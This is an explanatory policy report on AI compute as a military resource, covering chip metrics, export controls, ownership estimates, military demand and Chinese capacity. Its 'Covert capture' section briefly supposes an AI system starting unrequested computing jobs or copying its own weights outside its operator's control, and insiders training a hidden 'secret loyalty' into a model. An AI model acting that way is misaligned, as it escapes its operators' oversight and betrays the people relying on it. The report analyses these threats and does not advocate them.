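# Compute as a strategic resource in military competition: who holds it, who controls access, and how it could be covertly captured

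## What is compute, and what would it mean to capture it covertly?

Compute is the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the chips that supply it. It is one of three technical inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms (the procedures by which a computer learns from the data). Governments began to treat compute as a military matter in the early 2020s. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, revised those limits a year later. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) justifies them on the grounds that models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of advanced weapons. *Compute is a Strategic Resource*, a 2025 essay from the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy),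 compares compute to oil and steel capacity in earlier wars because it is scarce, concentrated and possible to withhold from an enemy.

Compute differs from oil in one way that matters a good deal for secrecy. A buyer has to take delivery of oil to burn it, but a customer can use a chip while it stays in a rack on another continent.

### From one chip to a data centre

The H100, for example, is a graphics processing unit (GPU) that the American company Nvidia announced in 2022. Engineers first developed GPUs to draw images, and the chips turned out to suit the arithmetic of AI. Nvidia designs the H100, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. According to NVIDIA (2022), each chip has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres of silicon. TSMC depends on machines that print circuit patterns with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

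Five stacks of fast memory, which hold 80 gigabytes in total, sit next to the processor. According to NVIDIA's specifications, the chip draws up to 700 watts and goes into servers that hold four or eight chips. Dedicated links inside each server let the chips exchange data much faster than ordinary connections. Special switches can extend those links to 256 chips, and a data-centre network connects the servers beyond that.

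A cluster is a set of chips that works as a single system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) notes that a cluster can be spread over several places, but that operators usually keep it in one large data centre because distance makes communication between the chips less efficient. The data centre houses the chips and supplies electricity and cooling. At full load, the chips alone in a cluster of 100,000 H100s would draw 70 megawatts.

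Operators use compute mainly for training and inference. Training builds a model by repeatedly adjusting a very large collection of numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit the examples in its training data. The computation required depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the data is reused. Inference is running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but a developer may run many copies of the model at once to serve a very large number of users. Developers also use compute to run experiments and produce artificial training data.

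Training produces a file of weights. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion of them. At one byte per weight, they take up 175 gigabytes, which is more than two H100s can hold in memory but fits on a portable drive. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without repeating the training, though they still need chips to run it on.

A chip's owner, host and user can all be different parties. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which maps the world's large AI clusters by country, cautions that a cluster's location does not show who uses it, since customers reach many clusters through cloud services. The research institute Epoch AI keeps separate datasets for the same reason, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute a developer uses from the compute it owns.

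### Three ways of counting

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of two numbers stored in a format resembling scientific notation. The size of a training run is the total number of these operations, and the speed of a chip is the number it performs per second. That speed depends on precision, the number of bits each number takes up (64, 16 or 8, for example), because a chip processes shorter numbers faster. On the H100, going from 16 bits to 8 doubles the speed.

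A regulator who wants to compare chips therefore has to decide which speed to look at. The US answer is total processing performance (TPP), which the Bureau of Industry and Security defined in 2023 as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add the product to a third. The computation in AI models consists largely of this step. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts the step as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS is usually the figure on the manufacturer's data sheet. Multiplying by the bit length offsets the speed advantage of shorter numbers. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the highest score counts.

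NVIDIA's data sheet for the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. According to a footnote in a copy of the data sheet on a Cisco website, that figure assumes sparsity, and the rate without it is half as large. Sparsity is a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros when they fall in a regular pattern. The export rule counts only dense calculations, which don't use this shortcut, so the relevant rate is 1,979 trillion operations per second. This gives 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, or about 15,800 TPP, half the result from using the headline figure.

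The same sum for other bit lengths, and for two related chips, gives the following.

| Chip and number format | Dense operations per second (trillions) | Bits | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 SXM, 8-bit | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| H100 SXM, 16-bit | 989.5 | 16 | 15,832 |
| H100 SXM, 64-bit | 67 | 64 | 4,288 |
| H100 NVL, 8-bit | 1,670.5 | 8 | 13,364 |
| A100 (previous generation), 8-bit | 624 | 8 | 4,992 |

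People generally mean the SXM version when they say "an H100". Its 8-bit and 16-bit scores match, as they should if accounting for bit length makes scores comparable across precisions. Its lower 64-bit score is not used because only the highest score counts.

The definition dates from 2023 and still seems to apply, although US rules have changed since. Under the regulations as CustomsMobile reproduced them in August 2026, licence applicants still calculated TPP from the same technical notes and added up the values for each chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the Bureau's November 2026 rule on rented chips also uses aggregate TPP, with a threshold of 12 million. TechCrunch converted that threshold into about 750 H100s or H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Dividing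 12 million by the H100's TPP of 15,832 gives 758, which suggests that the formula has not changed.

Researchers who estimate how much compute a company or country has mostly use a more intuitive unit, the H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 rates about 2.3, so a million of them equal 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The older A100 rates about 0.32. One H100-equivalent equals roughly 15,800 TPP, but the two measures diverge for any chip whose TPP is highest at a bit length other than 8. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world's cumulative total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. The November rule's 12 million TPP is about 1/20,000 of that total.

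The main weakness of both units is that they measure only peak arithmetic. A chip can only work on data that has reached it from memory or from neighbouring chips, and the speed of that transfer often limits inference. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 because it uses the same processor, even though its memory is larger and faster. Useful capacity and peak arithmetic can also grow at very different rates across a whole industry. Jason Li of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold. H100-equivalents are therefore better for comparing holdings of similar chips than for judging what someone can do with them.

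### Why chips are easier to control than code

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why a government that wants influence over AI would start with compute. Large clusters are detectable because they need thousands of specialised chips and a lot of power. Chips are excludable because a seller can refuse to supply them. They are also quantifiable, in units like those above. Finally, a handful of companies control key steps of chip production, so a government that can regulate those companies can affect nearly everyone who depends on them. Data, algorithms and trained models mostly lack these properties because they are information, which can be copied almost for free while the original stays in place.

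Model weights are therefore hard to control, even though training them takes an enormous number of chips, which are easy to control. A government can keep a rival from buying 100,000 chips, but weights trained on that many chips can still leave the country over a network connection.

The four properties are also weaker than they first appear. Excludability applies to possessing a chip, but people can use chips over a network without possessing them. Chips are easy to count for someone with access to the servers and purchase records, but much harder for an outsider. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Algorithms improve, so a given amount of hardware achieves more each year and a fixed limit on hardware becomes less effective. Some specialised systems, including military ones, may be dangerous while needing little compute. Controls also give people a reason to evade them. Starting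 with chips still makes sense because the alternatives are worse, but the case is strongest for large quantities of new chips and rather weak for small quantities or anything that can be sent as a file.

### Covert capture

Covert capture means gaining use or control of compute, data, model weights or a laboratory's systems without the knowledge of those responsible for them, primarily the owner and the operator. Where chips move under an export licence, it makes sense to include the agency that grants the licence. Otherwise the definition would exclude a very clear case of covert capture, in which a data-centre owner knowingly serves a forbidden customer and falsifies the records.

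A foreign state can capture compute covertly in several ways. Its hackers can break into a developer's network and copy the weights of a model. It can set up a front company that buys chips, lies about who will use them and ships them on, which export officials call diversion. It can also rent chips through remote access. *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, gives the usual meaning of that term, which is that the customer uses the computing power of chips in another company's data centre and never receives the chips. Renting becomes covert capture when the customer is acting for someone else and hides it, as when a small firm in a third country passes everything on to a client it does not name. No hardware crosses a border, and the operator records a paying customer.

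An insider already has legitimate access. An engineer might run private work on a cluster under the name of an approved project. A few executives might use part of a laboratory's capacity for purposes unknown to its board and government. Insiders might instead tamper with the model by training into it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against the system's stated purpose. Everyone else would keep using the model and paying for the compute, unaware of the tampering.

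The party that takes control could also be an AI system. Developers give some systems the means to start computing jobs, write software and open accounts. Such a system could start jobs nobody had asked for, or copy its own weights to a machine outside its operator's control. This meets the definition if the system acts without authorisation and its operators have not noticed, whether or not it has intentions. If a person instructed it to do these things, that person has captured the compute and the AI system is a tool.

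These can overlap. A state may recruit an insider, and a thief who has stolen a large model's weights may then need somebody else's chips to run them. The odds of discovery also depend on what is taken. Chip time used by one person is unavailable to others, so stolen compute could show up as missing capacity or an unexplained power bill, whereas copying a file leaves nothing missing.

When a government requisitions a data centre or an army occupies one, the seizure is open, so the owner knows at once and can respond by cutting connections or calling on allies. Capturing compute covertly benefits the captor by delaying that response.

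Lawful purchase and rental are not covert capture either, even when the customer is unwelcome. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), companies headquartered in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips for some years, but apparently could rent time on them in South-East Asian data centres. The US government now maintains that its 2023 rule had forbidden such rentals all along. Either way, a Chinese company did not capture compute covertly if it rented under its own name from an operator that knew who it was and hid nothing from regulators, though it would have if it had used a borrowed name.

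## How much does military strength depend on compute?

Capturing compute is worth the effort for a state only if compute adds to its military strength. IAPS argues that it does, and compares compute to oil and steel on the grounds that it is scarce, concentrated, controllable, and useful to armed forces as well as economies. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

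### How far the comparison with oil goes

Compute seems to be scarce, though prices are weak evidence for it. IAPS points out that a flagship Nvidia GPU costs three times what one did five years earlier, after inflation. But the newer chips are also better (the H100 has about three times the total processing performance of the A100), so the price per operation may hardly have risen. Physical bottlenecks are stronger evidence. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, the Center for European Policy Analysis, lists chip factories, packaging, fast memory, electricity generation and grid connections as constraints on supply. Shortages already affect American arms makers. According to Kommersant's *FT узнала о нехватке ресурсов у оборонного сектора США из-за дата-центров*, which relays a Financial Times report, the head of their trade association said that AI demand had raised the price of memory chips and that factories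 were moving capacity away from the older chips his members use.

Concentration is easier to show, since by IAPS's figures about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputing capacity is in the United States. IAPS's main evidence that compute can be controlled is that the US government already restricts chip exports. That proves a government can make chips harder to get, but not that it can stop a rival from using them.

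Military usefulness has the least support of the four. IAPS notes that AI companies spend heavily on compute (OpenAI reportedly spends nearly ten times as much on it as on salaries) and that models trained with more compute tend to score higher on tests. Both are good reasons to think that compute produces better models, but commercial data can't settle whether better models win battles.

Compute differs from oil in several ways. When the United States embargoed oil sales to Japan in 1941, Japan's reserves began to shrink because ships and aircraft burn fuel. A country that loses access to new AI chips can keep using the ones it has for years. The embargo slows the growth of its computing power and leaves it with ageing hardware, which matters in a long competition but perhaps very little in a war that starts next month. A country can't stockpile chip time, because unused hours are lost,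 but it can store the results of past computation as trained weights. Better algorithms also let the same chip do more useful work each year, while the energy in a barrel of oil stays about the same.

Steel capacity is a closer match for compute. A mill lasts for decades and its output can become ships, tanks or rails, much as one cluster can analyse intercepts this week and train a model the next. But an army can't fight a modern war without steel or fuel, whereas it can fight without AI chips, roughly as armies did in 2015. It may be slower than its opponent, and how much that matters depends on what the opponent does with its chips.

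### Which military uses need the most

Military uses of AI need vastly different amounts of compute. The table gives rough orders of magnitude, from lowest to highest, though the middle rows overlap.

| Use | What the compute does | Rough need |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and sensors | Runs a small model on the device itself | One low-power chip per device |
| Planning and logistics | Runs language models and forecasting software for staff | A few to hundreds of data-centre chips |
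| Intelligence analysis | Runs models continuously over intercepts, images and documents | Hundreds to thousands |
| Cyber operations | Runs many copies of a very capable model to search software for flaws | Hundreds to thousands, more if speed matters |
| Weapons simulation | Solves physics equations at high precision | Thousands or more, often of a different kind |
| Training a frontier model | Adjusts the weights of a very large model | Around 100,000 for months |

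The Pentagon's AI projects fall into several of these rows. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) describes Swarm Forge, which pairs people with machines, and Agent Network, which puts AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) into command systems. A third project, Ender's Foundry, speeds up simulation and testing.

Captain Kyle Dotterrer of the US Army, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, points out that ships, aircraft and drones often lose their connection to the cloud, so models have to run on the hardware aboard. That hardware has its own power limits and engineering problems, so a country could own a million data-centre chips and still have none suitable for a drone.

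The usual measures of compute, such as H100-equivalents, are also a poor guide to capacity for weapons simulation. Such simulation traditionally relies on 64-bit arithmetic, at which the H100's TPP is only about a quarter of its headline figure. Nor is it a precondition for having the weapons. The United States designed its first hydrogen bombs in the early 1950s on computers far weaker than a modern phone.

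The compute needed to train an AI model varies widely. Epoch AI estimates that AlexNet, a small image-recognition model from 2012, took about 4.7×10^17 operations, and that xAI's Grok 4, a frontier model from July 2025, took about 5×10^26, roughly a billion times as many. The Grok 4 figure is an outsider's estimate, since developers rarely publish their own. An H100 chip has a peak 16-bit speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 30% of that speed, one chip would train AlexNet in 26 minutes, while 100,000 chips would take more than six months to train Grok 4. A drone's vision model might well take a hundred times as much computation as AlexNet, but a single chip could still train it in under two days.

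### What it takes to run ten thousand agents

Most armed forces will run models that somebody else has trained, so inference matters more to them than training. The following example doesn't describe any actual military system.

Take a model that uses 100 billion of its parameters (another word for weights) to produce each token, which is a word or part of a word. Each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, so a token takes about 2×10^11 operations. An H100 at 30% of 10^15 operations per second then produces

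(0.3 × 10^15) / (2 × 10^11) = 1,500 tokens per second.

Running ten thousand agents that each write 50 tokens per second means generating 500,000 tokens per second, which takes about 330 chips. At 700 watts each, those chips would draw about 230 kilowatts, which is tiny for an AI data centre.

This calculation counts only arithmetic, and memory may well be the tighter limit. At one byte each, 100 billion weights take up 100 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two H100s. The chips must read all those weights from memory to produce a token, which takes a pair of H100s about 15 milliseconds. If the pair served a single agent, it would produce fewer than 70 tokens per second instead of 3,000. Operators can raise the total by serving many agents with each reading of the weights. But 60 agents on one pair would have only about a gigabyte each for their working notes, and an agent working through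 long documents can need many times that. Many large models also have far more weights than they use for any one token, and the chips must store them all. The calculation also leaves out the computation needed to read the agents' input, as well as peaks in demand, failures and spare capacity. The true number could easily be several times 330.

DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* allows a rough comparison with real usage, using figures from the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, on the 2026 war with Iran. US forces used the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining battlefield data and choosing targets, to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Agents processed 894 million tokens a day, an average of about 10,300 per second, which is the output of seven H100s on the assumptions above. Stanley did not mention the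 size of the models or the peaks in demand, and the count covers only agents, but even if the estimate were a hundred times too low, 700 chips would have been enough.

Yet Stanley also called compute a bottleneck and said that his only sleepless nights came from the fear of running out of it.

### What exactly is in short supply

One explanation is that the Pentagon can't use most American chips for secret work. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, gives the most detailed account, based on unnamed current and former officials. US spy agencies run their classified models mainly on Amazon's cloud, in data centres physically separate from commercial ones. The newest versions of ChatGPT required Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which need liquid cooling and a lot of power. The agencies had not budgeted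 for suitable buildings, and the resulting shortage of chips hampered the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) in testing and using those versions.

The White House approved a request for $9 billion and moved another $800 million to speed up purchases. Officials still expected a long delay, because companies cannot quickly convert a commercial data centre for classified work. In the meantime, the White House let the NSA keep using an Anthropic model, partly because it also runs on older chips, even though the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain threat. A White House spokesman dismissed such leaked claims as unverified but did not specifically deny the shortage.

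Complaints about compute predate the Iran war. In a summary of its work on generative AI, the Department of Defense (2024) named technical talent and sufficient compute as the two things its plans depended on. An opinion article in Stars and Stripes (2025) called compute the biggest constraint on operational AI and described GPU access as uneven across the department.

The department, which the Trump administration has renamed the Department of War, makes much the same complaint in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), describing its GPU clusters as fragmented, disconnected and bought ad hoc. It asks for $46.0 billion for AI infrastructure, close to the $47.0 billion it seeks for munitions. The money would pay for regional computing centres, some beside military commands abroad, and computing units in containers that can move with the forces. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly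 $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a $29.5 billion initiative to build hardened data centres cleared for highly classified material.

Officials who want $46 billion have a strong incentive to stress the shortage. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the request is in a $350 billion package separate from the annual defence bill. In November 2026 lawmakers had not yet advanced that package, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*, which relays a report by Breaking Defense.

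### The case that other things matter more

Sceptics accept that compute is useful but doubt that a shortage of it is what holds armies back. Dotterrer, who makes this case most fully, argues that new ideas in AI spread within months through published papers and open-weight models, which anyone can download. By his figures, these models trail the best ones by only about three months. He concludes that nobody can keep a breakthrough to themselves for long, so the advantage goes to whoever first turns a widely available model into a working military tool. That takes compute, but also engineers who understand military problems and institutions that adopt new software quickly. The US Army trains such engineers but promotes them less often than other officers.

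Data may be a tighter constraint than either. In MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026), officials from the Defense Logistics Agency say their agency handles about 13 billion transactions and is still trying to settle on a single authoritative source of data. Some weapon parts take two to five years to reach the forces, so a model that predicted demand early would be valuable. But more compute won't make its predictions reliable if the records it uses contradict each other.

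The software around a model also matters. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an unnamed US official who said that 20 minutes with a commercial model at home accomplishes what takes four hours on government systems. The official blamed GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial models, which could not connect to an inbox or other programs and did not let the official build agents. The last complaint is odd, because DefenseScoop (2026) had reported three months earlier that the department had created more than 100,000 customised agents. The same report mentions a waiting list for training, for which 50,000 people had already signed up. One official's experience isn't a measurement, but more chips would not close a twelvefold gap that comes from permissions and missing connections.

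Targeting software is only useful if forces have munitions to fire. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* opens with the weaknesses that US operations in 2026 exposed. It lists shallow munitions stocks, limited industrial capacity, slow procurement and the failure to work the lessons of recent wars into training, but not a lack of compute. Maven may have helped US forces strike 13,000 targets, but it's unclear how many they would have struck without it, and faster targeting uses up missiles sooner.

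David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, takes the opposite view. In *Data centers could help determine who wins the next war* (Ma, 2026), he warns that a shortfall in data storage and computing capacity "could be catastrophic", because victory will go to the side that can sense, decide and act faster. Much of what he describes is storage and communications, which armed forces needed long before they had AI chips. But speed is an advantage, and he is probably right that it will require more computing as more weapons and sensors supply data.

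Poor integration keeps demand for compute low for now, but solving the problems the sceptics describe would create the shortage that Deptula fears, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. MeriTalk reports that the Pentagon's central data programme reaches about 3 million users. If each of them kept one agent running at 50 tokens per second, they would need 100,000 H100s by the earlier arithmetic, instead of seven.

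### Do better algorithms make compute less important?

Dotterrer cites an estimate that algorithms need about three times less compute each year to reach a given level of performance. If that rate held, a training run that needed 100,000 chips in 2025 would need about 3,700 in 2028. This is a serious objection to treating compute like oil, because countries with fewer chips might reach the same capability only a few years later. In *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026), Katja Bego of the think tank Chatham House similarly expects that a shift towards cheaper, "good enough" models would help smaller powers compete by finding uses for AI and spreading them widely. She deliberately leaves aside how well such systems perform in battle.

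IAPS replies that cheaper capability has so far increased the demand for compute. The Chinese company DeepSeek matched GPT-4's performance in late 2024 at about a tenth of the training cost, and companies kept buying chips. When algorithms improve, developers train larger models and serve more users. IAPS adds that if having less compute were an advantage, countries would tax imports of AI chips instead of negotiating for them. Rostoum says that demand has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than efficiency has improved. Most of this evidence concerns companies with hundreds of millions of customers, so it doesn't establish that an army needs ever more compute, although the spy agencies' wish for the newest models is some evidence that it does.

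A country with ten times its rival's chips still has ten times the effective capacity after both adopt the same algorithmic improvement. The value of that advantage depends on the task. Once a drone can reliably recognise a truck, further computation adds little, and falling costs will bring that ability to small states and militias. Extra computation is more useful in cyber operations, because an attacker has to find flaws before the defender repairs them. Cheaper inference lets both sides run more agents, but the side with more chips can still search more code in the same time.

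## Who owns the world's AI compute?

Private American companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds and data centres, held 71% of it at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The five are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of those come from its own TPU chips. Chinese companies together own just over 5% of the world total, less than any one of the top American hyperscalers.

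The world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China's 5% share was about a million, or ten times the number of chips it takes to train a frontier model. Many companies own those chips, so it would be hard to use them all for one project. But most of the military uses in the previous section need only hundreds or thousands of chips, far fewer than China has.

Epoch's ownership estimates stop at December 2025, and the totals have quickly become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. Ownership shares change more slowly; the hyperscalers took seven quarters to gain eight percentage points.

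### How to count other companies' chips

Companies rarely disclose how many AI chips they own, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates most holdings from chip sales. It converts the AI chip revenue of companies such as Nvidia and AMD into a number of chips, then divides the chips among buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports of big purchases. For a few owners, such as Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), it uses the capacity of known data centres instead.

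Because most of these inputs are uncertain, Epoch runs the calculation many times with different plausible values and publishes the middle result with a range, which for Google's TPUs is 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. An Epoch AI newsletter put the hyperscalers' share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60%, but given this uncertainty, a difference of a few points probably means little.

Chips are also counted as sold before they are in use. Sellers book revenue on delivery, often to a company that assembles servers, and the final owner then needs weeks or months to install the servers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the usual delay was three months, and about 12 million if it was six.

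The percentages are an imperfect measure of ownership. Outside investors own part of some data centres that Epoch credits to a single technology company, and lenders may have a claim on the chips. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Counting the smuggled chips would raise it to 8% or 9%, based on the median estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Nearly a quarter of the total belongs to neither the hyperscalers nor Chinese companies. SpaceX and the cloud company CoreWeave own some of that, but Epoch labels much of it "Other".

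### Four ways to have compute

People who say that a country "has" compute may mean that its companies own the chips, that the chips are on its territory, that its people use them or that its law applies to them. The same chips can count toward different countries depending on which meaning is used. Suppose an American cloud company keeps Nvidia chips in Malaysia and rents them to a Chinese developer. Epoch's ownership data would credit the chips to an American company, a count by location would credit Malaysia, and a count by user would credit China. Malaysian law governs the building, Chinese law binds the customer, and US law binds the owner. The United States also claims that its law applies to the chips wherever they are.

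In a crisis, Malaysia could seize the building, and the American owner could cut the customer off, either by its own choice or on orders from the US government. The Chinese developer could do neither, but it would keep any weights it had already downloaded.

Even between the United States and China, the balance depends on what one counts.

| What the estimate counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
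| Chips by owner, end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | At least 71% | Just over 5% |
| Chips by final destination since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 72% | About 10% |
| Older Epoch estimate of compute by country (Tao) | About 70% | About 15% |

The American share hardly changes, but the top two rows agree partly by coincidence. A Microsoft data centre in Ireland counts only towards the 71%, and a small company's chips in Texas count only towards the 72%. The true share for American owners is higher than 71%, because that figure leaves out SpaceX, CoreWeave and other American companies.

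The Chinese share triples from the top row to the bottom row. Epoch's destination estimate, published in October 2026, combines customs records with data on domestic production. Customs records may include servers that reached China without a US licence, which could explain part of the gap between 5% and 10%. But customs data are also far from complete. AEI's *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025) calculates that domestic production and reported imports account for only half of the chips of all kinds that the United States consumes. The rest presumably arrive inside finished products. AI chips often travel inside servers, so an analyst has to guess what each server contained.

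The 15% figure comes from *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025), which cites Epoch. Lists of known data centres miss unannounced sites, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats Epoch's data on Chinese sites as a lower bound because information on China's computing infrastructure is scarce. But American sites are missing too, so the estimate of China's share could be too high or too low.

Chinese figures provide a rough check on Epoch's estimate. Tao reports that a Chinese industry conference put the country's AI capacity at 788 exaflops in June 2025, or 788 quintillion 16-bit operations per second. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed gives about 800,000 H100-equivalents. The market research firm IDC expected 1,037 exaflops by the end of the year, or about 1.05 million H100-equivalents, which is about 5% of 20 million. The match may be partly luck, since the Chinese total could include older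 or smuggled chips that Epoch leaves out, but it makes a Chinese share far above 10% at the end of 2025 hard to believe.

### The tenants

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, each with the range that Epoch considers 90% likely.

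| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | Likely range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million (18%) of the 16 million chips that were probably running. All five developers together used about 38%. If only 12 million chips were running, the shares would be 24% and 51%. Much of the remaining compute selects ads and posts for social media users or serves the hyperscalers' other cloud customers.

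Of the estimates for the three largest users, OpenAI's is the firmest, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and network, so 1.9 gigawatts would run 1.3 million H100s. A newer Blackwell chip needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s, so an all-Blackwell fleet would equal 2.3 million H100s. OpenAI has a mixture, and Epoch guesses the proportions to reach an estimate of 1.74 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services gives 1.64 million. Anthropic's figure depends heavily on a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI had an obvious interest in making its competitor look small.

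Rental deals can change who uses chips without moving them. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, about 280,000 H100-equivalents, plus part of its larger neighbour Colossus 2. Even Google, the largest owner, agreed to rent 110,000 of SpaceX's chips from October 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) points out that much of Google's compute is unavailable to DeepMind because Google rents it out or needs it elsewhere.

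### Who makes the chips

The supply of AI chips is even more concentrated than their ownership. Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about two-thirds of the world total. Google's TPUs account for most of the rest and make Google less dependent on Nvidia than other hyperscalers are.

The leading AI chips still depend on Taiwan. Taiwan's TSMC supplies two of the three chip components that Epoch AI tracks: the advanced silicon wafers and the packaging that joins processor and memory. TSMC depends on ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. The third component is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside the processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it.

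CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, because new factories take years to build. More spending therefore can't remove this limit quickly.

China faces more severe versions of the same bottlenecks. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. The Chinese company SMIC manufactures Huawei's chips, and SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that a high proportion are defective, partly because they are large and partly because of export controls. IFP, another American think tank, attributes China's shortage to export controls on chip-making equipment. It wants those controls tightened, so it has reason to stress their effect.

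Memory may be the harder problem. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories increase their output. Over the same period, Nvidia's lead in computation per gigabyte should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Because the two gaps multiply, Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028 if it had no foreign memory.

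*China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), claims that even a hundredfold increase in output by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's level. That looks exaggerated, since a hundredfold increase from 1% of Nvidia's output would equal all of it. CFR's example of selling three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in a single year is more useful. On Epoch's figures, those chips would provide about three times all the AI compute Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. China's share therefore depends at least as much on US decisions about chip exports as on Huawei's production.

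### What Horinger shows about Chinese capacity

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is an example of what China can build without American chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, puts its computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, its electrical power at 170 megawatts and its cost at $6.4 billion. It has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre.

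Epoch reached this figure largely from satellite images. Construction crews began clearing the land in October 2023. In June 2025 an image of the first AI building showed coloured smears over some of the fans on its cooling towers. Satellites record each colour at a slightly different moment, so moving fans look smeared, and running fans suggest running computers. A second building was working by May 2026, when cars were parked in front of it, and a third by August. Epoch estimated the power from the cooling equipment and the compute from the chips Huawei had available, the Ascend 910B and 910C. Images can't show how many server racks are full, so the total could be far from the true figure.

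The chips also use electricity inefficiently. Horinger provides about 480 H100-equivalents per megawatt, roughly half of what Epoch's estimate implies for OpenAI's fleet. A country with spare electricity can tolerate this, but it still has to produce more chips to get the same computing power.

Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a larger data centre than Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, with about 123,000 H100-equivalents. It too runs on Huawei chips, which TikTok's parent company ByteDance may own and use. Epoch expects the site to triple in size by late 2027. DeepSeek plans a third data centre with at least 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips, according to a Bloomberg report cited by TechNode (2026). Epoch's projection for Horinger implies that each of these chips equals about half an H100, so the site would have roughly 80,000 H100-equivalents, about as many as Horinger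 has today. DeepSeek wants the chips only for inference, and the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

### Fewer places to guard, more to lose in each

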